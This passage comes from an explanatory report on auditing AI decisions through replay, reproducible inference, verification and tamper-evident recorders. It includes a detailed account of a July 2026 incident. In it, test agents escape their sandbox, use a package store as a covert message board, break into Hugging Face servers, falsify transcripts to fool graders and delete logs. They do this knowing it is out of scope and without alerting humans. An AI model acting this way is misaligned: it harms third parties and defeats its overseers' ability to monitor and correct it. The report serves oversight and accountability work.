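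The reply is less helpful to an applicant who needs an answer this month. It also works best if the supplier keeps the model, because researchers compute the Jacobian lens from the model's weights and build natural language autoencoders from copies of it. With the vectors alone, an investigator could use existing probes or lenses, but could not test a suspected cause by changing a pattern and seeing whether the answer changes. If the supplier has kept the model and the exact input, an engineer may be able to recompute the activations and would not need the 131 gigabytes.

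## The view that enough should be kept to run the computation again

People who favour replay want access to the activations without the cost of storing them. A network's activations follow from its weights, the tokens it reads, and the software and hardware that run it. The words it writes also depend on the random seed. An operator who keeps these few items can recompute any activation when somebody questions a decision.

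Storing the tokens instead of the activations saves nearly all of the 131 gigabytes that the activations from a long run would take up. The weights need another 140 gigabytes for a network with 70 billion of them at 2 bytes each, but one copy serves every run. The operator also doesn't have to decide in advance which layer, token or concept to record, because a replay can produce them all.

### What to keep, and one replay

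| What the operator keeps | Why a replay needs it |
|---|---|
| A copy of the weights, and its hash | The engineer runs the copy and uses the hash to check that it is the right version |
| The exact tokens, including the system prompt | Even a different date in the prompt can change the answer |
| The sampling settings and the seed | They reproduce the random choices |
| Software and hardware versions | They affect how the computer rounds numbers |
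| Every reply from a tool | The tool may give a different reply today |

Suppose Clara complains about her refusal, and the bank runs its own model. An engineer loads the stored weights, computes their hash and compares it with the one in the log. The engineer then feeds the whole transcript, including the outdated lending policy, through the network in a single pass. This involves no random choices, because the transcript already contains every word the model wrote. It is also faster than generating the text was. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) reports that a network often reads text three to five times as fast as it writes it. The engineer can save the activations at the sentence "Contract type makes no difference" and examine them with a probe or the Jacobian lens.

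To check that the model really wrote that sentence, the engineer has to generate the text again. Most modern software for running language models adds random noise to each token's score and picks the token with the highest total:

total = score + temperature × noise

Suppose the temperature is 1 and the choice is between "approve", with a score of 2.0, and "refuse", with 1.7. If the seed produces noise of 0.1 for "approve" and 0.6 for "refuse", the totals are 2.1 and 2.3, so the model picks "refuse". The same seed produces the same noise, so the replay picks "refuse" too. The engineer also learns that the model would pick "approve" about 57 per cent of the time across many seeds, so Clara's refusal was partly due to chance.

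When the agent calls a tool during the replay, the software has to return the saved reply instead of running the real tool, which might send Clara a second refusal letter.

If a replay produces different text from the original, the fault may be in the software that serves the model. Karvonen and colleagues mention a bug in Anthropic's service that went unnoticed for weeks. It prevented the most likely tokens from being chosen, and some answers to English questions contained Thai or Chinese characters. A replay on working software would have produced normal text, so engineers would have known to check the server before suspecting the model. But this test works only if a server without faults produces the same text twice, and most servers do not.

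### Why the same input can give different outputs

Computers store a network's numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each addition. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 down to 1,000, and the second 4 disappears in the same way. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, then rounds 1,008 up to 1,010. A network computes sums with thousands of terms, so the order of addition slightly changes its scores. When two tokens have nearly equal scores, a slight change can reverse their ranking, and all the text after that point may differ.

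Engineers have often blamed this on processors that work in parallel and finish in an unpredictable order. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, gives a different explanation. A server handles several customers' requests in a batch, and its software divides up the sums differently depending on the size of the batch. The same batch gives the same numbers, but the batch size depends on how many people are using the server. The wording of Clara's refusal may therefore have depended on how busy the server was that morning.

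To measure the effect, the researchers gave a Qwen model with 235 billion weights the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times. They set the temperature to 0, so the model always took the most likely token. They still got 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed at the next token, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and eight with "New York City".

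The fix made the software add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 texts were then identical. In a separate test on a smaller model, a batch of 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the ordinary software, 55 seconds with the first version of the fix and 42 seconds with an improved one. The researchers had not put much effort into making it fast. The fix works only if the hardware and software stay the same, so the operator has to record both.

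vLLM and SGLang, two widely used programs for running language models, have since adopted this approach. *LLM-42* (2026) found it a poor fit for busy commercial servers. If one customer in a batch needs repeatable output, the whole batch has to use the slower method, which cut tokens per second by 56 per cent in one test. *CoRun* (2026) instead pads the batches so the model always works on the same shapes, which lets the server keep much of its faster software.

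*Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports the most encouraging figures. It found that many fast routines already give the same result for any batch, and that output varies because the server switches between routines. Fixing the few values that determine the switch made output repeatable at 1.04 to 1.17 times the normal delay per token, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the serving programs' own repeatable modes. The system's designers took these measurements themselves, with settings tuned to each load, but if the figures hold up, speed will no longer be a strong objection to replay.

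An engineer who only wants to examine the activations does not need to repeat the computation exactly. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) compared activations from an 8-billion-weight model's original run and a later single pass. Even at the 2,048th token, 99.5 per cent of the 128 largest numbers in the last layer had the same order of magnitude (in powers of two) in both, as did 91.5 per cent of all 4,096 numbers. A broad pattern such as "self-employed" would probably survive differences of this size.

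### Recomputing a sample

A regulator may not trust the bank to replay its own decisions. The bank could have used a cheaper model than the one it named, or swap the weights after a complaint. One precaution is for the bank to publish a hash of its weights, called a commitment, before it makes any decisions. Nobody can work out the weights from the hash, but the bank cannot later produce different weights that match it.

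The commitment does not show that the bank used those weights for Clara. To test this, the regulator can recompute a random sample of decisions, allowing for differences in rounding.

TOPLOC makes the recomputation easier to check by saving a fingerprint of the original run. Every 32 tokens, the provider's software saves the 128 largest activations in the last layer, compressed to 258 bytes. The verifier recomputes them and counts how many differ in order of magnitude. Ong and colleagues set the limit at 38 mismatches out of 128. Unaltered runs on different hardware and software never exceeded 28, while runs with an altered prompt never fell below 67. The method made no errors in their tests, but they chose the limits after looking at the error figures, so some errors are likely in practice. They also warn that small changes to a prompt or to a model's weights are much harder to detect.

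A bigger problem for an investigator is that the fingerprint doesn't show where the text came from. A dishonest provider could write the reply with a cheap model, or by hand, and then run it through the right model to get a valid fingerprint. A bank could invent a chain of thought and get a valid fingerprint for it in the same way.

Token-DiFR, the main method of Karvonen and colleagues, closes most of this gap by using the seed. The verifier computes the total for every token, then subtracts the total of the provider's claimed token from the highest total. In Clara's case, if the bank claimed the model had picked "approve", the difference would be 2.3 − 2.1 = 0.2. For an honest provider, the difference is almost always zero, because more than 98 per cent of its tokens match the verifier's. The method adds no overhead for the provider, since the text is the only evidence needed.

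In tests on three models, it reliably detected weights compressed to 4 bits, a common way to save money, within 300 tokens. It scored above 0.999 on a measure of accuracy where 1 is perfect and false alarms are capped at 1 per cent. Subtler changes took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. When the verifier had to allow for several kinds of hardware, the standard version could not reliably detect two small faults in one of the models, though other ways of combining the differences did better. A second method, Activation-DiFR, compares compressed activations and needed only two tokens to detect the 4-bit weights, but it has the same weakness as TOPLOC with text that somebody else wrote.

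These methods can give a regulator good evidence that the bank generally runs the model it claims. They are less useful for checking a single decision that depends on one word, because a small share of tokens differ between runs even when the bank uses the model it claims.

### Proving the computation without showing it

All of these methods require the verifier to have the weights, which a supplier may refuse to hand over. A zero-knowledge proof avoids this. It is a file that shows somebody did a computation correctly without revealing its secret parts. The supplier publishes a commitment to its weights and attaches a proof to each reply, and anyone can check the proof against the commitment.

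The difficulty has been the amount of computing required. Ong and colleagues estimated from the figures for an earlier system, zkLLM, that a 2,000-token reply from a 13-billion-weight model would need about 23 days of work for one stage and 18 for another. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a faster method. The provider commits to all the values in a run, which takes 5.8 milliseconds, and then reveals only those along a path through the network. Checking takes about 12 milliseconds. By comparison, zkLLM took 388 seconds to produce a proof for a 7-billion-weight model and 2.4 seconds to check it. The faster method is less secure because it relies on an assumption about how networks behave, whereas zkLLM relies on cryptography.

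Full proofs became much more practical in November 2026, when Anthropic released FlashProve. Its performance figures appear in Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026). *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a system that proves longer texts but does not hide the weights completely, so it suits models whose weights are already public.

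| | Sable | FlashProve |
|---|---|---|
| Largest model tested | 32 billion weights | 400 billion weights, about 17 billion in use for each token |
| Longest text | 16,384 tokens | 1,024 tokens |
| Computing needed for a proof | 41 to 50 times as much as running the model | 72 to 94 times as much |
| Size of a proof | 141 MB for 4,096 tokens | 19 MB for 1,024 tokens |
| Time to check on one processor core | 19 seconds | 21 seconds |
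| Tokens checked | the whole reply, including random choices | one by default, with an option to check all |
| Hides the weights | no | yes |

The computing figures for the two systems are relative to different software, so they are not directly comparable. Solberg puts the price of a proof for 4,096 tokens at 6.4 cents. At that price a bank could afford to prove its mortgage decisions, but an agent's run of 100,000 tokens is still far too long for either system.

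Both also require the bank to change the model, because they avoid rounding differences by proving the results of a version that uses only whole numbers. Sable's version agrees with the original on the most likely token at 86.3 per cent of positions. Ticong's *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* points out that none of 192 replies from ordinary software matched FlashProve's whole-number version at every position. FlashProve also assumes that the model makes no random choices, as Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) notes. So the bank would have to make its real decisions with the whole-number version rather than add proofs to the system it already has.

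### The same rule for every applicant

The idea of proving decisions in this way predates today's language models. In *Accountable Algorithms*, Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2016) discuss computers that approve loans, grant visas and select taxpayers for audit. Full openness about the program is often a poor remedy because it may expose private data or help tax cheats avoid an audit. They argue that an organisation can instead prove that it followed its own rules.

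The organisation first publishes a commitment to its decision policy. For each person, it then provides a zero-knowledge proof that this policy, applied to that person's data, gives the result the person received. *Accountability in the Governance of Machine Learning*, a Max Planck Institute for Informatics talk abstract about such a protocol, describes an audit log that the public can check and that guarantees all decisions were made under the same policy. If the bank had quietly applied a stricter rule to Clara than to everyone else, it could not produce a valid proof for her under the shared commitment.

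But a bank can apply a bad rule to everyone. If it had committed to the program that never tested the exception for Boris, the self-employed applicant, it could have produced valid proofs for all 25 people who were wrongly refused. Anna's proof would also be valid, because the classifier treats everyone with an umbrella company's payslips the same way. *Accountable Algorithms* (2016), a summary of the argument, offers a partial answer by suggesting that policymakers specify invariants, which are facts about a program that hold for every input. One invariant would be "The program tests the exception before it applies Rule 12", and a bank that had to prove it would have found the error before Boris applied.

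No such invariant is available for Anna, since nobody can write down in advance the correct label for every set of payslips. Kim (2017), in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination*, objects more broadly that technical tools alone cannot prevent discriminatory outcomes, because the causes of bias often lie in social processes outside the code.

### Changing one input

An engineer with a working replay can also change something and see whether the decision changes, which no stored record allows. Researchers call such an altered replay a counterfactual run.

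Suppose the engineer removes the umbrella company's name from Anna's payslips and runs the classifier again. If her score for self-employment falls from 0.62 to 0.31, the name was a large part of the reason for the label. The engineer could also delete Boris's contract and run the program again. If it still refuses him, the contract has no effect on the decision, although it should under Rule 12. The engineer would have found the misapplied rule even if the bank had never logged which rules ran.

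Agents are harder to test because they make random choices. If the engineer gives Clara's agent the 2025 policy and it approves her, the approval may be luck. Reusing the original seed helps only until the first changed word, because the same noise then applies to a different text. It is better to run each version many times with different seeds:

| Version of Clara's file (invented figures) | Refusals in 100 runs |
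|---|---|
| Original, with the 2023 policy | 96 |
| 2025 policy | 8 |
| Original, with a different phone number | 95 |

The last row is a control. Any change to the input can alter the text a little, so the engineer needs to know how much an irrelevant change alters it. Here the irrelevant change has almost no effect, so the old policy is clearly the cause.

Counterfactual runs can also mislead. Payslips with no employer's name may be unlike anything in the training data, and the network may respond to the missing name itself. A label may also have two causes, each sufficient alone. If Anna's irregular monthly pay would have led to the same label, removing the employer's name would change nothing, and the engineer might wrongly conclude that the name played no part.

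### What a replay cannot bring back

With the 2025 policy, Clara's agent would probably ask her employer whether her contract is permanent. The original agent never sent that request, so the bank has no reply on record. The engineer can invent one or ask the employer now, though the answer may have changed. Most counterfactual runs of an agent eventually need a reply that was never recorded, because a different decision leads to different questions.

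Even an exact replay fails if the operator did not save the tools' full replies, and AgentTrace stores only summaries of them. The audit trail by Ojewale and colleagues contains hashes, which can confirm that somebody else's copy of a document is genuine but cannot be used to restore the document. A replay also cannot repeat the loan officer's decision to sign off the refusal.

The most serious gap is losing access to the model. The supplier of a rented model may delete it when a newer one is ready, or keep it but refuse to let outsiders run it. If the supplier does the replay itself, the regulator has to trust the result or ask for a zero-knowledge proof. A law that relied on replay would therefore have to make suppliers keep every model for as long as people can dispute its decisions. Storing another 140 gigabytes for each version is cheap, but keeping the old software and processors working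 so that the results still match would take more effort.

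## What the records of the July 2026 Hugging Face intrusion could and could not show

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the servers of the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. OpenAI had kept the agents' transcripts, including their raw chains of thought, and let outside researchers read more than a thousand of the transcripts. This is the best-documented investigation of AI agents so far, so it is a good test of how much each kind of record helps.

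Two of the researchers worked for METR, which tests advanced AI models, and the third worked for Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices and published their findings as METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI published its own technical report the same day.

### How the agents reached Hugging Face

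The agents were taking ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures hacking ability. Each agent receives a program with a known security flaw and must use that flaw to obtain a secret string, called a flag. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally block such work and ran the agents in sandboxes, closed computing environments with no direct internet access.

Some of the tasks were probably impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 have never been solved by any model, according to OpenAI, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. Agents that could not solve their task looked for ways to cheat. They found that a shared store of software packages let them leave messages for each other and reach the internet. About 1,200 agents used this improvised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. They ran commands on 41 of the workers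 that process its datasets and downloaded four private code repositories. Roughly 95 per cent of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent, and the rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. Four days later, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored with an outside service, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them because of the break-in. Hugging Face's investigators had also found the address of OpenAI's package store. The companies were able to establish whose agents had broken in from ordinary records of actions, without needing the agents' reasoning.

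### Reconstructing the order of events

The investigators had two main sources. One was a copy of the message board, whose roughly 1.2 million entries, most of them fragments of files, made up more than 70,000 messages and files. The other was a set of about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. Both sources were text, so the investigators had no activations to examine.

From these, METR worked out the main sequence:

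| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 July, 23:00 | An agent with an impossible task starts the main message board |
| Night of 8 July | Agents work out how to calculate the flag for any task |
| 10 July, 09:40 | An agent finds working Hugging Face credentials on the public internet and posts them |
| 11 July, 04:40 | An agent gets a Hugging Face server to reveal private data |
| 11 July, 16:00 | An agent runs its own commands on a Hugging Face worker |
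| 12 July, 01:30 | A large share of the agents stop at the same moment |
| 13 July | Hugging Face shuts out the agents that remain |

The investigators have not been able to explain why so many agents stopped at once on 12 July, although METR suspects that something outside the agents ended their runs.

### Why the agents attacked

An investigator who saw only the actions would probably conclude that the agents were stealing answers. OpenAI describes the attack similarly, as an attempt to find or steal solutions.

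The transcripts suggest that the agents broke into Hugging Face to look for information about how the scoring worked, so that they could deceive the scoring software. They could already calculate their flags, but they had read the paper that describes ExploitGym and believed that the software would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had obtained its flag by the wrong method. OpenAI was not using such a check, and as far as METR could tell, the agents could have scored full marks by submitting the flags they had calculated. An engineer who wants to prevent another attack needs to know about this false belief, which no log of actions could have revealed.

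The evidence for the motive is good but not conclusive. METR had AI analysts label the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. The analysts found that 97 of the agents had written about getting information on the scoring, and 89 about finding solutions or other agents' past runs. They labelled learning about the scoring as the main motive for around 60 per cent, and finding solutions or past runs for roughly 30 per cent. The investigators did not have time to check these labels carefully, and they thought the two motives were often hard to tell apart.

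The agents also knew that they were exceeding their instructions. In samples of 10 to 30 transcripts, METR found strong evidence that agents often described the activity as unintended, and no case where an agent concluded that hacking Hugging Face was part of its task. One agent acknowledged that the attack was out of scope, then wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious. A search of all the transcripts found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, but none did.

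Experiments with hints have shown that a chain of thought can leave out what influenced a model, so these statements may not be reliable. In this case, however, the agents' actions matched their reasoning. The agents also made great efforts to disguise their actions but no apparent effort to disguise their reasoning. One explanation METR suggests is that OpenAI tries to avoid training its models on their chains of thought, so the models may never have learned to treat their reasoning as something a scorer would read.

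The July transcripts could not show where the agents' habits came from. OpenAI looked for the origin in older records from the main model's training. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It broke into the location where the original was stored and copied it, and the scoring system rewarded the result. This kind of unauthorised probing became more common over one of the training runs that produced the main model. An operator that kept transcripts only from deployment would not have had this evidence.

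### Matching messages to the agents that wrote them

It is hard to tell from an anonymous message on the board why an agent posted it. The investigators therefore tried to trace messages back to the actions that produced them, so that they could also read the agent's reasoning just before it posted.

This also let them measure how complete their transcripts were. They drew 100 messages at random and had an AI analyst search every transcript for the action that produced each one. The analyst found the exact action for 93. For six more it found the agent but not the action, and for one it found neither. Two of the six came from an agent whose environment had been reset, and which later wrote that it did not remember sending them. A sample of 100 has a margin of error of about five percentage points, but the result is good evidence that few important agents were missing.

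An earlier version of this test had much worse results. OpenAI first gave the investigators about 285 transcripts, which it had chosen by searching for keywords connected with the intrusion. Of 100 random messages, 15 concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators could find who had written only three of these in the transcripts. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and found six. It then ran a larger test and concluded that the transcripts contained roughly 30 per cent of the relevant activity.

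So OpenAI used a simpler rule to assemble a second set, taking every ExploitGym transcript from the relevant week that mentioned the message board. This set had 1,196 transcripts, some of which were already in the first. The investigators did not discover that agents had successfully falsified parts of their own transcripts until they had this larger set. The records had existed all along, but the first set left out most of what had happened, which the investigators noticed because they could compare it with the whole message board.

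### Missing times and missing activity

The transcripts recorded roughly when each run started and ended, but not when the agent took each action. OpenAI said it did not have enough time and computing power to reconstruct those times. This is a serious gap when hundreds of agents are reacting to one another, because the order of their actions shows who learned what from whom.

The investigators looked for moments when an agent happened to see the real time, for instance because it had asked its computer for the date, and estimated the times of the actions in between. To test the method, they hid about 139,000 known times one by one and estimated each from its neighbours. Half of the estimates were within about 12 seconds and 99.8 per cent were within five minutes, but the worst was about nine hours out. The test overstates the method's accuracy, because known times tend to cluster and a time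 is easier to estimate when many known times are nearby. Three agents appeared to have falsified a record before the agent that made the technique popular did, but METR could not rule out that the estimated times were wrong.

Some activity was missing altogether. Each agent worked in a container, an isolated environment that the system sometimes reset to an earlier state. Resets erased the agent's most recent activity from its transcript, although its messages stayed on the board. METR estimates that resets removed 3 to 4 per cent of what the agents did after finding the board. Other transcripts ended too early. Allowing for both problems, the investigators believe they had a bit over 90 per cent of the activity on the message board between 7 and 13 July. Agents also communicated elsewhere, though apparently much less, and the copy of the board did not cover those exchanges.

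These gaps hardly affect the main findings, since 90 per cent of the activity is enough to work out what hundreds of agents were doing. They would matter far more in a dispute about one decision. If a bank's transcripts were equally incomplete, they might lack the step where its agent misread an applicant's contract.

### Records that the agents changed

The agents expected software to read their transcripts, so they worked together on ways to falsify them. At least 96 transcripts, or roughly 7 per cent, contain falsified tool calls, where the transcript does not match what the agent's tools did. The true share is probably higher, because the search missed at least one case that the investigators already knew about.

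All the falsifications that METR found were small and obvious tests. More ambitious ones might have escaped notice, but the investigators would then have expected to find some of intermediate ambition. The agents' reasoning also helped the investigators, because many agents wrote openly about what they were testing. A log of tool calls without the reasoning would have been easier to falsify convincingly.

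Agents also tried to remove things from the record afterwards by editing and deleting log files inside their own containers. This did not affect what the investigators read, because OpenAI's system recorded the transcripts separately. A 2026 preprint by Qin, Schmotz and colleagues also found that agents can alter logs within their reach. The message board is less certain evidence than the transcripts, because OpenAI copied it on 20 July, a week after agents had gained administrator rights over the package store that held it. METR saw agents try to delete messages but never succeed, and considers it unlikely that they changed the board in any important way.

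The two reports appear to conflict about the transcripts. OpenAI writes that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors use, but METR found altered output in the transcripts OpenAI supplied. These statements could both be true if those logs are separate from the transcripts METR received. Neither report explains the difference, which matters to anyone who relies on OpenAI's monitoring.

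### A model that nobody could run again

After the incident, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the main model and withdrew it even from its own researchers, so the investigators could not question it or test it under different conditions. For example, they could not find out whether the agents would have attacked Hugging Face if every task had been solvable, or if an agent had never found the message board.

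Locking the model away was a sensible way to contain it, but it also removed the best means of testing explanations. OpenAI still has the weights in restricted storage, so its engineers could in principle replay a single transcript to recover the activations. Repeating the whole incident would be far harder, because hundreds of agents were responding to one another and to live servers at Hugging Face, and a small change in one run could alter many others.

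In a related experiment, OpenAI built a new test of how often a model attacks infrastructure during ExploitGym. It found that the rate can fall more than a hundredfold when the model has the instructions and surrounding software of OpenAI's public products. The result is encouraging but preliminary, and the report does not name the model tested.

### AI analysts and their mistakes

The three investigators could not read 1,300 transcripts of this length in six days, so they gave most of the work to agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents searched the transcripts for particular kinds of behaviour and picked out passages for the investigators to read. The agents also wrote well over a thousand pages of their own, much of it hard to follow.

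The work used about $400,000 in model credits, which OpenAI provided free. That comes to about $300 per transcript, although some of the credits went on the message board and on repeated work. An operator could afford to investigate one major incident this way, but not every complaint.

The analysts also made mistakes. One overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. More subtly, the analysts often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. When an agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change under an innocent description, the analyst's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second analyst, asked to review the case, suggested that the first might have overstated how worrying it was.

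GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. METR noticed no deliberate lies in the model's analysis but could not exclude them. An investigator could reduce this risk by having a different company's model repeat the most important searches. The investigators judged that people with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but that they themselves could not have done the work in the time they had without AI help.

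### Warnings that did not stop the runs

OpenAI says that around 26 May, well before the attack, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. The report does not mention what the team did about it.

On 27 June a security tool raised an alert because something was scanning OpenAI's research network. The staff who responded traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and saw that agents were using the package store as a message board and as a route into the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

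A third warning came on 4 July, when the agents used the package store so heavily that it crashed. The next day, staff found that someone had gained administrator rights over it. They took the store offline, rebuilt it with tighter restrictions and reported the flaw to its developer. OpenAI restarted the evaluations on 7 July. The incident managers had still not understood the significance of the message board, and within two days agents had built a new one. The alert that led OpenAI to stop the runs came on 19 July, six days after the attack on Hugging Face had ended.

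In June, the records worked as expected. The responders used them to find the right evaluation and see what the agents were doing, but misjudged how serious it was. More detailed logs would probably not have changed that judgement. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some of the early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

### What OpenAI has promised

Before the incident, OpenAI's chain-of-thought monitoring focused mainly on its staff's use of coding agents rather than on research runs. The agents wrote down their plans to attack Hugging Face, but no monitor was checking what they wrote. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have given the security team more than a day's warning.

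OpenAI has since extended the monitoring to reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards successful attempts, and to evaluations of its most advanced models. It aims to cover every run in which a model can use tools. The system should notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and the most severe alerts should reach someone at any hour. If staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that such an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the run. It is also developing a way to end evaluations automatically if nobody responds, and drawing up rules on which behaviour staff must report and who may order a shutdown.

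The rule about pausing is probably the most useful of these promises, because it addresses the mistake of 27 June. That alert was genuine, so the new rule would have required staff to stop the run if the system had rated the alert as severe. The promises have less to do with the quality of the records. OpenAI does not commit to recording the time of every action, although missing times were among the investigators' main difficulties, or to keeping transcripts for a fixed period.

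### Who set the terms of the investigation

Critics have argued that the investigation was too narrow and not truly independent. OpenAI chose the period examined, 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts came from its last week. The investigators agreed to answer seven questions, one of which OpenAI requested. They were not to examine whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, how the behaviour had arisen in training or whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate.

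OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report, except a general description of the investigation's scope and terms. The investigators' private version quoted more than 100 passages of raw reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the published version, so the investigators paraphrased others. Critics add that METR and Redwood depend on OpenAI's goodwill for access to the next incident, which gives them a reason to be gentle.

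The investigators acknowledge part of this, writing that the risk of discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in affected some of their decisions about wording and redactions. But they stand by their conclusions. They took no payment apart from the credits, and they state that OpenAI removed nothing important to those conclusions except where the report notes it. They also point out that OpenAI invited them back twice and supplied much more data when the investigators explained what was missing.

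This defence of the report's contents is convincing, especially since the report openly describes the weaknesses of its own evidence. But the defence does not address the complaint about what OpenAI left out. On 19 July, for example, agents gained administrator control over part of OpenAI's own computing infrastructure. The only account of that episode in the two reports is OpenAI's, and the outside investigators had no transcripts to check it against.

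## Building systems that cannot act without being recorded

Some of OpenAI's agents falsified parts of their transcripts in July 2026. A transcript is weaker evidence if the agent can influence what goes into it. Engineers can reduce this risk by building the system so that the agent can act only through a recorder it does not control. The main idea comes from the 1970s, when computer scientists were trying to stop people from reading secret files.

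### A checkpoint that nobody can avoid

The US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reports the conclusions of a panel that looked for a way to do this safely even if one user was a hostile programmer. The panel recommended a reference monitor, a checkpoint that every program must go through to use a file, a device or another program, and that checks each attempt against a list of what the program's user is allowed to do.

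The checking mechanism must be tamper-proof and must run every time. It must also be small enough for people to analyse and test completely, because otherwise nobody could know whether it met the first two requirements.

*Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* (Anderson, 1972) gives GCOS III, an operating system for Honeywell computers, as an example of failure. The hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory, but to read or write data the program had to call the operating system, most of which ran with that check suspended. Anderson explains that the hardware of the time offered either full access to memory or very little, so even routine services ran with full access, and a mistake in any of them could let an intruder in. The operating system was not a reliable checkpoint either, because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were far too many to analyse.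 Testers had also broken into it several times.

The panel also doubted that engineers could secure an existing system by repairing the flaws that testers found. If a team of testers fails to break in, the owner learns only that this team found no way in. Likewise, if an operator asks a few engineers to get round a recorder and they fail, the operator learns only that those engineers found no way to do it.

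### Putting the recorder between the model and its tools

An agent's requests to its tools pass through ordinary software, which is a natural place for a checkpoint. Suppose the bank runs its mortgage agent in a closed environment that can connect only to a gateway. The gateway records each request and then forwards it to the land registry or the mail server. It runs under its own account, and only the gateway holds the passwords for the tools and the key that signs the log. If the agent tries to contact the registry directly, the network blocks the connection. Even if the request got through, the registry would reject it for lacking a password.

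Few agents seem to work this way. Yu (2026), in *From Goals to Aspects, Revisited*, finds that current frameworks for building agents apply logging inconsistently and scatter security checks across the code for individual tools. A programmer who adds a tool can easily forget the logging. Yu proposes keeping the logging code in one place and having the compiler insert it into every marked function, so that the software writes an entry before the function runs. This should reduce omissions, but a programmer still has to mark each function, and Yu's sample code does not check whether the entry was saved. The logging also runs inside the agent's own software, so an agent that can change its code could remove it.

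A separate gateway is also easier to verify. The agent framework in Yu's case study has 129,040 lines of code, while Agent Flight Recorder, a prototype, has about 1,500. A few engineers could check 1,500 lines thoroughly, although they would still have to trust the operating system underneath. They could not check a language model as thoroughly, which is a good reason to keep AI out of the recorder, even for a task as harmless as summarising entries.

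The gateway has to cover every route out of the closed environment. In July, OpenAI's agents reached the internet through a store of software packages that they needed for their work. A bank could similarly leave a shared folder or a printer uncovered. The gateway records the agent's written reasoning only if the bank also sends the model's replies through it.

### Record first, then act

The order of the steps matters. If the software posts Clara's refusal letter and then writes the log entry, a crash between the two leaves a letter with no record. A safer sequence is:

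1. The agent asks to send the letter.
2. The recorder writes an entry containing the request.
3. The recorder waits until the storage device confirms that it has saved the entry.
4. The recorder passes the request to the mail server.
5. The recorder writes a second entry with the mail server's reply.

The wait is necessary because an operating system normally holds new data in memory for a while before saving it, and a power cut before then destroys it. If the system crashes after step 3, the log may list a letter that never went out. This is much better than a missing entry, because an engineer can see which letter is in doubt and check the mail server for it. Each request should carry a unique number so that the mail server can discard duplicates if the recorder resends it.

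*The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (Beshane, 2026) measures how waiting for storage to confirm a record affects performance. The paper describes a prototype that decides whether a request to an AI system complies with a policy, records the decision and returns a signed receipt. The software signs the receipt with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. The receipt gives the record's place in the sequence. An operator can choose not to wait for storage to confirm the record, but the receipt shows whether it had done so.

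| What the software does | Median delay | Requests per second |
|---|---|---|
| Decides without recording | 0.001 ms | 1.7 million |
| Records and signs without waiting for storage | 0.14 ms | 27,193 |
| Records, waits for storage and signs | 16.0 ms | 244 |

These figures are for four simultaneous streams of requests on an Apple M4 Pro processor. The median delay was about 4 milliseconds with one stream and 32 with eight. Total throughput stayed near 243 requests per second in every case because the software saves records one at a time to keep them in order.

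The bank could easily tolerate the delay. If an agent made 300 tool calls for one application, and the recorder waited 16 milliseconds for each of two entries per call, the run would take 9.6 seconds longer. At 244 entries per second, the recorder could handle about 35,000 such applications a day. An online service with thousands of requests a second would need a faster design, perhaps one that saves a group of entries together and then releases all their actions, as many databases do.

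Beshane also tested how the software recovers after a crash. When it restarts, it removes an incomplete final record, but does not open the log if any complete record is damaged or a record number is missing from the sequence. Checking and sorting 100,000 records took 961 milliseconds. If the software cannot save a record, it stops instead of skipping a number and continuing.

The evidence comes from one computer and one simple text-matching policy, with no language model. Beshane wrote the paper after finding that the released prototype of an earlier version did not reproduce its published performance claims. The paper also describes what the new version cannot do. For example, somebody who controls the whole machine could replace the program, the keys and the log together.

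### A hash chain with four entries

Recording an action before it happens does not stop someone from changing the entry a month later. A hash chain, like the one in the audit trail by Ojewale and colleagues, makes such changes detectable. As a formula:

h_i = H(h_{i−1} ‖ r_i)

Here r_i is entry number i, h_i is its hash, H is the hash function and ‖ means "joined to".

For example, a toy hash function could add the number in each entry to 37 times the previous hash and keep the last three digits, with the chain starting from 0. Suppose the bank later changes "2023" to "2025" in entry 2 to hide that its agent used the outdated 2023 lending policy.

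| Entry | Original hash | Hash after the change |
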